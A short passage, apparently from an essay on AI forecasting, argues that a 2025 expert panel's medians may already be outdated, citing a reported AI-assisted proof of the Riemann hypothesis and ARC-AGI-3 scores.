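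The panel has no such incentive, but AI has already moved faster than the panel expected in at least one area. In its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Alpöge and Claude proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, about a year later. Most of the experts probably didn't expect this so soon, though one early success doesn't prove that 60% was too low. The spring survey came before that proof and before any AI had scored 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so its medians may already be out of date.
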